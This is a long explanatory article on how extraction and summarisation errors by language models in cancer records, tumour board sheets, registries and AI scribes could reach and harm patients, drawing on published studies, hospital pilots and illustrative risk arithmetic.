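A wrong value in a database harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it and the correct value would have led to better care. The value might reach the doctor through a summary of the patient's history, a cancer registry, a list of candidates for a drug trial, or the sheet read by a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's treatment.

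The chance of catching the error depends on where it ends up. Several specialists read a tumour board sheet, and one of them may know the patient. If a model wrongly leaves a patient off a trial list, usually nobody checks the omission, because staff review only the patients on the list. An error in a registry rarely affects the treatment of the patient it describes, but it can affect later patients through research that uses the data.

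### The arithmetic of harm

The chance that an extraction error harms a patient is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that everything before it has already happened:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(someone uses the value) × P(it changes the treatment) × P(every check misses it) × P(the wrong treatment does harm)

Here is an example for one field on the tumour board sheets of 10,000 patients. All the probabilities are illustrative.

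| Step | Probability | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model records a wrong value | 0.02 | 200 |
| The value appears on the sheet | 0.50 | 100 |
| The error would change the treatment | 0.20 | 20 |
| The doctor preparing the case misses it | 0.30 | 6 |
| The board misses it too | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| The wrong treatment harms the patient | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The model's 200 errors harmed about one patient. This result depends heavily on the proportion of errors the board misses, 0.40, which assumes that someone at the meeting looks at the scans or the original reports. If the board reads only the sheet, it cannot notice the error, however many people attend, so the 0.40 becomes 1 and the number of patients harmed rises from 1.2 to 3.

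In the third step, the error must cross a treatment threshold, and many errors do not. The model that added two tumour diameters called a T2 breast cancer T3. That error changes the stage group for some patients but not for others, and it lowers the model's accuracy on T equally in both cases.

### An omitted metastasis before curative surgery

Suppose a woman has a large, high-grade sarcoma (a soft-tissue cancer) in her thigh. The radiologist describes several lung metastases near the end of a long CT report, and the model leaves them out. The tumour board sheet therefore shows an operable tumour with no distant spread.

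*When AI joins the table* (Dehdab, Afat and colleagues, 2026), a study of a German sarcoma board, includes example treatments in its scoring rules. For a large, high-grade tumour, the example was chemotherapy, then radiotherapy, then surgery. For a high-grade sarcoma that had already spread, it was chemotherapy with doxorubicin and ifosfamide. Omitting the spread could therefore lead the board to recommend a major leg operation to cure a cancer that the operation cannot cure. This would not always happen, because surgeons sometimes remove a small number of lung metastases as well.

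Imaging is the best check here because the scans do not depend on the extracted text. If a radiologist shows the CT images at the meeting, the metastases will probably be visible. The same scoring rules call for CT of the chest, abdomen and pelvis and MRI of the limb when staging a high-grade sarcoma, with no points for a chest X-ray in place of the CT. If the patient has months of chemotherapy and radiotherapy first, a repeat scan before surgery gives the team another chance to see the metastases. A patient who goes straight to surgery may not have another scan.

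The opposite error can deny a patient a cure or lead to unnecessary treatment. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, describe a patient without symptoms whose tumor board thought lymphoma unlikely and unanimously chose to follow up with MRI scans. Gemma, an open model from Google, described the same patient as having a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and newly spread to the central nervous system. It recommended palliative radiotherapy to the whole brain, radiotherapy to the hip, a family meeting and discharge to a nursing facility. If the notes mentioned lymphoma as a possibility, Gemma presented a possible diagnosis as certain rather than inventing one, but the recommendation would be just as dangerous.

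### A prostate score of 3+4 recorded as 4+3

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which adds two numbers for the patterns in which the cancer grows. The more common pattern comes first, and pattern 4 is more aggressive than pattern 3. A score of 3+4 means the cancer is mostly pattern 3, and 4+3 means it is mostly pattern 4. Both add up to 7, so a field that holds only the total doesn't show which one the patient has.

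Men with 4+3 cancer at surgery are more likely to develop metastases and die of the disease than men with 3+4, according to *Decipher identifies men with otherwise clinically favorable-intermediate risk disease*. Pathologists now put 3+4 in grade group 2 and 4+3 in grade group 3.

The Gleason score also helps determine a man's risk group under the widely used guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. According to *Trends in Active Surveillance for Men With Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer*, the NCCN's intermediate risk factors are a Gleason score of 7, a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) between 10 and 20 ng/mL, and a clinical stage of T2b or T2c. Intermediate risk is unfavourable if a man has a score of 4+3 or at least two of these factors. Otherwise, it is favourable. *The highest percentage of Gleason Pattern 4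 is a predictor* adds another NCCN condition for favourable risk, that fewer than half of the biopsy samples contain cancer.

A man with a PSA of 6, a small tumour, and a Gleason score of 3+4 in 3 of 12 biopsy samples has favourable risk, and active surveillance is one of his options under the guideline. If a model records the score as 4+3, his risk would be classed as unfavourable and his doctor would be more likely to recommend surgery or radiotherapy. If his PSA were 14, the same error would not change his risk group, because he would already have two risk factors, which is enough to make his risk unfavourable.

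Active surveillance means regular PSA tests, examinations, MRI scans and repeat biopsies, with curative treatment if the cancer progresses. *Active surveillance should be considered for select men with Grade Group 2* says its main benefit is preserving urinary, sexual and bowel function, which treatment can damage. Researchers disagree about whether a man with 3+4 cancer should choose it. Gandaglia, Leni and colleagues (2023), in *Active surveillance should not be routinely considered in ISUP grade group 2*, point out that no randomised trial has compared it with surgery or radiotherapy in this group. So even when the error changes a man's treatment, it is hard to say how likely the change is to harm him.

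The urologist can catch the error by reading the original biopsy report, or a second pathologist by reviewing the slides. If the biopsy report also gave the grade group, "4+3" beside "grade group 2" would reveal the mistake. A pathologist who examines the whole prostate after surgery may report 3+4, but that is too late to change the decision to operate. The team may not suspect an extraction error even then, because scores often differ between the biopsy and the removed prostate.

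If a model records a Gleason score of 4+3 as 3+4, a man with a more dangerous cancer than his record shows may go on active surveillance. Repeat biopsies would give doctors a chance to find the mistake, though perhaps only after a year or more.

### A swapped side before an operation

In the copying tests described earlier, models left out the side more often than they swapped it, but swaps were common in summaries of stroke procedures. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23 to 25%, and the wrong side of the blood vessel accounted for about 45% of the hallucinations. The paper suggests that this is because the reports mention sides and vessels so often. The models it names, such as Mistral 7B,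 are small and old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that swaps can be common in text full of "left" and "right".

Hospitals have more specific safeguards against a wrong side than against a wrong stage or grade. Before the operation, the surgeon marks the site, ideally while the patient is awake and can object. Just before the first cut, the team pauses for a surgical time-out to confirm the patient, the operation and the side. For a patient with a tumour in one kidney, these checks should catch a wrong side on the tumour board sheet, provided the team compares the sheet with the scan. If someone filled in the consent form and the operating list from the same sheet, all three documents would list the wrong kidney.

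The checks are weaker for the woman in the invented report, who had cancer in both breasts. If her pre-operative sheet had swapped the two tumours, the plan would be to remove the whole right breast, which had a 7 mm tumour, and only part of the left, which had a 24 mm one. She would expect surgery on both sides, and both would be marked, so a team that confirmed only "both breasts" at the time-out would miss the swap. The team would have to use the scans or biopsy reports to confirm which operation each breast needed.

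### How an error becomes established history

An error can look more reliable each time it is copied. The woman's CT report described a liver lesion as "possibly a metastasis". Suppose a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" enters "yes" for liver metastasis. A second model summarises the record as "liver metastasis". A doctor, reading the summary in a hurry, writes "known liver metastasis" in the next note, and the tumour board sheet then lists stage IV breast cancer. Anyone who checks the sheet will find that the summary and the doctor's note agree with it, although both repeat the first model's misreading of the CT report.

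In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for an April 2026 National Academies workshop, Lee describes how an error could spread from an AI-written note to the patient's problem list, then to a registry and the hospital's analytics database. Lee calls it "laundered history" when the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed. The slides do not measure how often errors spread this way.

Yim and colleagues provide some evidence that checking a text against the patient's record is a poor test of whether it is right. They split Gemma's tumour board recommendations into facts and scored them. Gemma scored 0.17 out of 1 when they compared the facts with what the board had recommended, but 0.61 when they looked for support anywhere in the patient's record. Most of what Gemma wrote had some support in the record, even though it mostly missed what the board had decided. An error already in the record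 would pass the same check.

Adding an extraction step can add errors. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each of 25 consultation transcripts and then write the note from the list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an experiment that went straight from transcript to note. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the extra step may not explain the whole increase. But when the model wrote the note, it had no access to facts missing from the list.

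Storing the source sentence beside each value helps only if the sentence comes from the original report. A quotation from the later clinic note would seem to confirm the woman's liver metastasis. A link to the CT report would show the word "possibly", and the report's date would prompt a careful doctor to look for a later scan, such as the MRI that ruled out the metastasis.

### Wrong facts in tumour board cases

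Dehdab and colleagues report one of the few documented examples of a false fact that led directly to a wrong recommendation. They gave GPT-4o doctors' letters registering 138 patients with the sarcoma board at Tübingen University Hospital, and prompted it to extract the facts before recommending treatment. Two sarcoma experts compared the model's recommendations with the board's decisions.

For one patient, the model wrongly treated surgery as already done, so it recommended adjuvant radiotherapy, which follows surgery, although the patient was having neoadjuvant treatment, which comes before it. For another, it reported a translocation, in which pieces of chromosomes change places, when the letter described extra copies of the MDM2 gene. Such changes help doctors tell one type of sarcoma from another. The team entered all the cases in a single chat, so a detail from one patient's letter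 could have ended up in another patient's answer, though the paper does not trace the errors to this.

A false fact changed the treatment in one of 138 patients (0.7%), but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. The experts judged the suggested treatment inappropriate for 16 patients, but they found invented or distorted information in only four cases in total, including the two above. At least 12 of the 16 unsuitable treatments must therefore have had another cause. Some may have come from omitted facts, which the experts did not count as a separate type of error.

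*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, at real tumor board meetings in Mainz. The models ran on an ordinary laptop and gave advice for 17 patients with head and neck cancer. The board made each decision before seeing the models' advice. The ethics committee allowed changes to a decision only if the advice included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

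That happened once, when Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up and the board added an examination to its recommendation. But board members judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) and gpt-oss-20b's in 14 of 83 (17%). Several members rated each case, so these are shares of ratings, not of patients.

Some of the errors began when a model mistook the purpose of a procedure in the record. In one case, doctors had examined a patient's throat under anaesthetic and taken tissue samples. A model classified this as an R1 resection, an operation that removes the tumour but leaves microscopic cancer at the edge. Another patient had a tonsil removed for diagnosis, and a model treated this as an operation to cure the cancer. The models also sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy, which limits how much more radiation a patient can safely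 receive.

An error can leave the treatment decision unchanged. In one case, a model recommended radiotherapy solely because of the result at the edge of the removed tissue, although the T category alone was reason enough. The reasoning was incomplete, but radiotherapy was still appropriate.

The Mainz study cannot show how often such errors would mislead a board, because its design kept the models from influencing the initial decision. In normal use, the board would read the sheet before deciding. At Mainz, a doctor checks every submission for completeness and accuracy before the meeting, but a hospital that used a model to save time might drop that check.

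Yim and colleagues tested the models' case summaries as well as their recommendations, using records from several American centres and University Hospital Essen. Oncologists gave the summaries average scores of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, but gave the recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6. The models tended to suggest more treatment, and more aggressive treatment, than the boards did. Boards made just under two recommendations per patient on average, while the models typically made three or more.

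A summary can get a good rating even when it leaves out facts. In one set of cases, the summaries scored about 40% for covering the facts in the oncologists' reference summaries and about 88% for the accuracy of what they contained, yet their overall rating was about 4 out of 5. Either many of the missing facts were unimportant, or the raters did not notice that they were missing. If the raters did not notice, a tumour board in a hurry probably would not either.

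Missing documents can do even more damage than missing facts. One patient's input contained only an old report. The board had recommended an endoscopy of the upper digestive tract with a biopsy, but Gemma produced a plan for stage IV prostate cancer, including hormone treatment and radiotherapy. The plan was detailed and medically plausible, and a reader could not have known from it that nearly all of the record was missing.

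### Reasoning errors and harmful recommendations

In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) studied how mistakes in a model's written reasoning relate to the quality of its advice. They first gave GPT-4 the 40 CORAL notes described earlier, with 15 extraction questions for each. Two reviewers sorted the errors into nine specific types. The team then removed the doctors' assessments and plans from 24 notes on prostate cancer and applied the same scheme to 822 answers about those notes.

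Roughly one answer in five contained an error, though the paper gives the overall rate as 23.1% in one place and 19.7% in another. Most were reasoning errors rather than failures to find or understand the text. After adjustment for other factors, the model was no more likely to make an error when recommending treatment than when extracting facts.

Of the 822 answers, 487 were recommendations. Two doctors scored each recommendation for its likely effect on the patient, from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (accurate and acceptable in practice). They also compared the recommendations with the NCCN guidelines. Those with reasoning errors scored much lower and departed from the guidelines more often.

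Three types of error were especially common among the recommendations that scored 1. The paper names the first two after biases known from research on doctors.

| Error type | What went wrong in the answer | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The model did not check that the information suited the question | It uses a PSA result from before treatment to judge whether the treatment worked |
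| Anchoring bias | The model relied too much on one piece of information | It plans treatment from the first biopsy and disregards a later scan |
| Stark omission | The model ignored information it needed | It recommends radiotherapy without considering earlier radiotherapy |

The scoring itself partly creates the link between errors and low scores, because a score of 1 or 2 requires an inaccurate answer and reasoning errors often make answers inaccurate. The finding that some kinds of error were worse than others is more useful. The study doesn't show how a wrong database field affects a later decision, because the model read the note and gave its advice in the same answer. The team also didn't measure how often doctors make the same mistakes on the same notes.

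### Omissions and errors at different stages of care

A much larger test with newer models suggests that the main type of failure changes during a patient's care. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer at two centres. They divided care into six phases and gave the models only the information doctors had at that point. A language model marked the answers against 17,688 criteria written for individual patients. It agreed with specialists on 80% of ratings, close to the 84% agreement among the specialists.

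Omissions were more common than errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which they were almost equal, at 7.1% and 7.4%. An omission here includes a recommendation that the model should have made but didn't, which is broader than a fact missing from an extracted record. These are the results for decisions, with all 30 models combined:

| Phase of care | Wrong decisions | Omitted decisions |
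|---|---|---|
| Tests before diagnosis and staging | 0.3% | 33.4% |
| Diagnosis | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| Staging | 48.2% | 3.1% |
| Treatment | 3.2% | 19.3% |
| Side effects | 7.1% | 16.6% |
| Follow-up | 1.0% | 30.4% |

Staging stands out because the models nearly always gave a stage, but nearly half of their staging decisions were wrong. They misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted nonspecific lymph nodes as metastatic, or combined T, N and M incorrectly. Even GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025 with the best overall score, got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong. It scored 90 out of 100 for finding and using the evidence for staging, but only 54 for the staging decisions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stage that is too high or too low may lead to the wrong treatment or the wrong intensity of treatment.

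GPT-5.1 still scored 94 out of 100 for its treatment decisions, but that score does not measure the harm a wrong stage can do. The model started each phase from the patient's real record rather than its own earlier answers, so a wrong stage could not carry over into treatment. It could carry over in a hospital that used one model's stage as input for the next model.

The wording of the request also affected what the models left out. With a broad, open-ended question, the quality of decisions fell in all 30 models, by a median of about 10 points. A detailed checklist improved decision quality slightly in 28 models, but it also led 28 models to make more claims that the record did not support. In one case, a model assigned higher T and N categories without enough evidence. A prompt that reduces omissions can therefore increase the risk of a wrong stage.

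### Ratings that found most errors minor

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to summarise 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Only 33 summaries were free of errors, while 42 contained hallucinations and 47 left out relevant information.

A senior emergency doctor then rated each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average was 0.57. Many of the hallucinations were harmless, such as standard advice on when to return to hospital that was not in the original notes.

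A few errors were more serious than the average suggests. The published counts add up to 122 errors, three of which scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm. In the worst, the model wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. It had filled in a passage that software had deleted to protect the patient's identity, so this error would be less likely with a complete note. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement. Three serious errors in 100 visits would be a lot for a busy hospital if nobody corrected them.

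These results also may not apply to cancer. The study covered only patients whom doctors had sent home, and each summary came from one fairly short note. A wrong M category often decides between two major treatments, which a wrong detail about a sprained ankle rarely does.

Asgari and colleagues' category of major errors is the closest measure of the treatment threshold, and it included 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions. Williams and colleagues instead found omissions more harmful, with an average harm score of 0.67, compared with 0.42 for hallucinations. The results probably differ because the models invented different things. In Williams and colleagues' emergency summaries, hallucinations were often routine advice or text that filled a deleted passage. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 30% of hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.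 Most of these appeared in the treatment plan, where a missing "not" can reverse an instruction.

Asgari and colleagues also proposed a harm scale that accounts for how many patients an error affects. It puts the death of one patient in the second-highest category and several deaths in the highest. A model extracting facts can repeat a mistake across a whole database. Nimble recorded T2 mouth cancers as T0 for 194 patients, so this error would deserve a higher rating than the same error in one record.

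All of these ratings describe potential harm, not harm that patients experienced. Williams and colleagues adapted a scale for actual harm to measure potential harm, and the doctors in Kenaston and colleagues' study judged advice that no patient had received. Such ratings can be too high, because someone may correct the error before it causes harm, or too low, because a reviewer who sees an error in one document cannot tell how many later notes will repeat it.

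Few studies rate even the potential for harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Actual harm would be far harder to measure. Buhr and colleagues calculated that they would need 150 patients just to compare how often board members rated two models' advice as hazardous. If the true rate of harm were 1.2 in 10,000, as in the illustrative example, a study that followed 10,000 patients would have about a 30% chance of finding no harm.

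## What hospitals and registries have seen in use

Tests on stored records can't show how a tool performs once staff depend on it, because reporting styles change, users ask questions that nobody tested, and the people who could notice an error are busy. A few hospitals and registries have published accounts of their own tools, but most cover summaries of records rather than single fields such as grade.

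### Cancer registries in Nebraska and British Columbia

*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital group, ended a pilot of an AI cancer registry tool whose accuracy peaked near 80%. The group has experience with AI, having put more than 25 of its own AI tools into use, as Gamble reports in *Inside Job*.

An accuracy of 80% is worse if it counts fields than if it counts whole records, as in the mouth cancer study. In a record of eight fields with independent errors, 80% accuracy per field would leave only about 17% of records without an error, while 80% accuracy per record would mean about 97% of fields were right.

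Judging by the results at UNC Health, 80% accuracy per field would not be unusual for extraction from whole records. But a registry saves time only if its staff can trust some of the output. If one value in five is wrong and staff can't tell which, they have to check every value against the notes.

The British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada has had more success with a narrower task. Its best-documented tool is a classifier that identifies pathology reports describing tumours the registry has to record. It does not extract stage or grade. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* that registry staff and developers agreed to aim for as few false positives as possible while keeping false negatives below 2%. The classifier's recall was over 98%, according to *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions* (2026), which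 is consistent with the limit on false negatives.

The registry built its tools on BlueBERT and GatorTron, small models that it trained on its own reports. When such a model only sorts reports into categories, it cannot make up a grade, but it can miss a report that the registry needs. At a false negative rate of 2%, the tool would miss 200 of every 10,000 reports on reportable tumours, and the registry would lose the stage, grade and side recorded in each. Some of these patients would still reach the registry through another report, since many people have both a biopsy and an operation.

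Gondara and colleagues advise against a goal such as "99% accurate" and suggest one such as clearing a two-year backlog of pathology coding with about the same accuracy as the current process. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical example in which an old system flags 400 other reports for every 1,000 on reportable tumours, and staff spend a minute on each of the 1,400. A new tool flags only 100 others and marks the sentences that led to its decision, so staff spend half a minute on each of the 1,100. This cuts the work from 1,400 minutes to 550.

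Of the 850 minutes saved in this example, 300 come from having fewer reports to read and 550 from reading each report faster. Faster reading is safe only if the marked sentences are enough to judge the report by. In the invented breast report at the start, a reader who saw only the sentence on specimen A would miss the second tumour.

The registry began design work in early 2021 and ran a pilot from September to November 2022, according to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*. The developers trained the model on two years of data that registrars had already validated, and analysed its errors.

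Gondara and colleagues also recommend a small audit before launch and regular audits afterwards, for example every six months, because a score on test data only approximates performance in daily use. Missed reports are the hardest errors to audit. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 reports, 2,000 of them describe reportable tumours, and the tool misses 2% of those. The 40 missed reports are then among about 8,000 that the tool rejected. An auditor who reads 200 rejected reports chosen at random would find one missed report on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

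The registry's team favours having staff take over cases that a model handles badly, and suggests automating only the fields that reach the accuracy a registry needs. A registry whose tool is 80% accurate overall might therefore keep it for some fields and drop it for others. Gondara and colleagues give no error rates for stage, grade or laterality, so their paper is better evidence on how to run such tools than on how often they are wrong.

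### Record summaries at Stanford

Stanford's hospitals in California have measured errors on a larger scale. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside the electronic record system. A doctor opens a patient's record, chooses a time range and asks a question, and a language model answers from the notes, test results and other documents. Stanford offered it to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. When the paper appeared, 1,075 people had completed the training and become regular users.

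Summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of the conversations from the first 12 weeks and found 719 summaries. On average, each had 0.73 hallucinations (statements without support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at most one such error. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 3.7, so the errors were concentrated in some of the summaries, much as GLM's extraction errors were in some of the mouth cancer reports.

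The rates had hardly changed since the pilot in July 2025, when 447 summaries averaged 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies. People read some of the errors during the pilot, and most of those concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, who had done what, or the overall purpose of a patient's care. Wrong timing was also a leading problem in the tests on whole records.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the counting, and its method affects the results. For each passage of a summary, a program retrieved up to 200 similar snippets of the record, each up to 500 characters long, and Gemini judged whether they supported the passage. The snippets totaled at most about 100,000 characters, while most queries drew on records several times as long. If the program missed the sentence that supported a true statement, the statement could count as a hallucination.

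Gemini was also instructed to treat a fact as unsupported if inferring it required outside knowledge. A summary that gave the category T1b for a 7 mm breast tumour would have lost a point, although T1b is correct. But Gemini could accept a mistake that a doctor had pasted from an earlier note. It also checked only what a summary contained, so the count leaves out omissions.

About 5% of users gave feedback, and a third of that feedback was negative. Requests to review a patient's cancer history got a thumbs up 74% of the time. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors can only object to errors they notice, and users who give feedback may differ from those who don't.

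ChatEHR also runs fixed tasks in the background, such as looking for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions on which they gave feedback. That figure measures precision and does not count the patients the tool missed. For fixed tasks, Stanford keeps a set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on and repeats the test whenever a model changes, which is much harder to do for open questions. Extracting grade or stage is a fixed task, so a registry could do the same.

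The tool can also find information that people have missed. One user described a lymph node biopsy that pathologists could not identify after almost 70 special stains. ChatEHR found that another institution had earlier diagnosed a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, and the pathologists then reached a definite answer. A fair estimate of a tool's effect on patients would include such cases as well as the errors.

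### What doctors noticed in summaries

In another Stanford project, doctors were asked to judge the output. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafted a summary of each patient's hospital stay. From August 2025, the 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them.

The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated the harm that the unedited text could have done as none in 88 ratings, mild in 21 and moderate in one. These ratings total 110, perhaps because some summaries got more than one, so they are not percentages of summaries. No doctor reported severe harm, but with only 100 summaries, the true rate of severe errors could plausibly be as high as nearly 4%.

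The one moderate rating was for an omission. The model correctly wrote that a patient had switched from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Every statement was true, but a reader could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk, so the moderate rating is open to dispute.

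ChatEHR's average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary suggests a much higher hallucination rate than 2%. If only 2% of its summaries had contained hallucinations, those summaries would have had to average about 36 each. However, the tools, tasks and counting methods all differed. Gemini compared every passage with the record, while the doctors reported what they noticed during a working day.

The doctors believed that MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed three minutes at best. Stanford suggests that correcting a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The hospital used the tool for another six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favor of a similar product from the supplier of its record system. The pilot did not measure that product's error rates.

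The University of California, San Diego, tested an early version of a summary tool that the company Epic builds into its electronic health record, before deciding whether to use it. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which ten doctors tried the tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 summaries. They noted missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times.

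Some of those omissions occurred because the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own answer. One doctor complained that the tool had summarised just two notes. Current models can take in far more text, so this problem should be rarer now. The tool also left out facts that were in the notes it had processed, such as the tests one patient was having before a possible kidney transplant.

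In one of the five erroneous summaries, the model wrote that the narrowing of a patient's heart valve was "moderate" when the cardiologist had called it "severe". Like a wrong tumour grade, "moderate" is a plausible value on the right scale, and the difference can change the treatment.

Kahl and colleagues also found that doctors sometimes gave a summary a positive rating and then criticised it in their comments. A hospital that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes would miss those criticisms.

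### Consultation notes from AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes that clinics already use and examined the resulting 565 notes. The consultations were recordings, many with actors as patients, or scenarios that the team wrote, and no real patient's care depended on the notes.

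Fox and colleagues used one AI model to search the notes for errors. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618 confirmed errors. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). Many were names, sexes and dates that a scribe with access to the patient's record might have taken from it. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes contained a confirmed error.

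Several of the errors have close parallels in extraction.

| In the consultation | In the scribe's note | Comparable extraction error |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother | Cancer in the patient's mother | Misattribution |
| Heart tracing still to arrange | Heart tracing done in clinic today | Misattribution to the wrong date |
| Inaudible answer to a question about allergies | Allergy to aspirin | Hallucination |
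| A choice between two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both | False certainty |
| "Suggestive of" gastroenteritis | No diagnosis | Omission |

The allergy error came from a consultation about chest pain. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a heart attack, so the false entry could have led a doctor to withhold it. The software filled a gap with a plausible value, as can happen when a cancer's grade is missing.

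The 31.3% is still a poor guide to errors in pathology data. A scribe works from speech, in which some words are inaudible and people correct themselves. In one consultation, a doctor mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the products recorded the splint as applied. A scribe also has to select what belongs in the note, while an extraction tool has a list of fields to fill. A pathology report stays in the record, so anyone can check an extracted "grade 3" against it years later, but a scribe's note may be the only account of what the patient said once the clinic deletes the recording.

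An extraction tool that reads the scribe's note will copy the mother's supposed cancer into the patient's database entry.

The error count also depends heavily on how strict the checker is. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again with the same model and evidence, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of proposed errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard they applied.

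The strict figure is probably too low. Two clinicians, working separately, judged 32 of 33 confirmed errors to be genuine, but they also accepted all 13 rejected errors that the team had mixed in among them. Either the strict models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown. The sample does not show which explanation is right.

Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86% in earlier audits of scribes in which people did the counting. Fox and colleagues think differences in method could explain a gap this large. In one of those audits, doctors reported omissions in 18% of their own notes, which is close to the new figure of 15.4% of notes. Fox and colleagues separately tested how well AI checkers detect omissions.

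### Why hospitals may not see the harm

The published accounts from British Columbia, Stanford and San Diego describe no patient harmed by a wrongly extracted stage, grade or side. This is only weak evidence of safety, because none of these projects followed patients to see whether a wrong value had changed their treatment.

Such harm may take years to appear. If nobody noticed that the summary had omitted the lung metastases of the sarcoma patient described earlier, a scan a year after the operation might show tumours in both lungs. Doctors would probably conclude that the cancer had come back, which is common after surgery, and nobody would have a reason to compare the first scan report with the summary.

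Even if someone suspects the software, the cause can be hard to establish. An investigator would need to know which model produced the value, and from which instructions and documents. Hospitals do not always have this information. None of the three scribe companies gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so the team could identify the software only by the dates of the consultations. When a hospital replaces a tool, as Stanford did with MedAgentBrief, reproducing the error may also become impossible.

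Some tools never appear in the hospital's own logs. *The AI That's Already Here*, from the Association of Cancer Care Centers, an American professional body, reports a survey in which 55% of respondents were using AI tools their organisations had not approved. Only 14% of staff had received formal AI training for their role. Staff may be reluctant to report an unapproved tool's mistakes because they would have to admit to using it.

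Poor reporting is also a general problem in medicine. *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*, in Healthcare Innovation, reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates risks to patients, ranked the difficulty of using AI in diagnosis first among its ten main safety concerns for 2026 and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth.

Since 1972, ECRI has run a free, confidential network through which hospitals and clinicians report problems with medical devices. It has now added a way to report AI errors, including wrong outputs, malfunctions and near misses, whether or not they reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

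ECRI points out that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often that output reaches a patient. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

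The survey covered all kinds of AI and does not show how many of those errors involved cancer records or caused injury. Its most useful result may be that 35% of respondents were unsure, because a hospital would expect many of them to know.

Reporting to ECRI's network is voluntary, and a short calculation shows how much harm it could miss. Suppose that doctors recognise half of all cases in which a wrong extracted value harms a patient, that they suspect the software in a fifth of those, and that someone files a report in a tenth of the cases in which they suspect it. These figures are guesses. The chance that any one case leads to a report is then

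0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

In the earlier illustrative example, errors in one field harmed 1.2 patients in 10,000. At that rate, the tool would harm 12 of 100,000 patients. If each harm had a 1% chance of being reported, there would still be about an 89% chance (0.99¹²) that the network received no reports.

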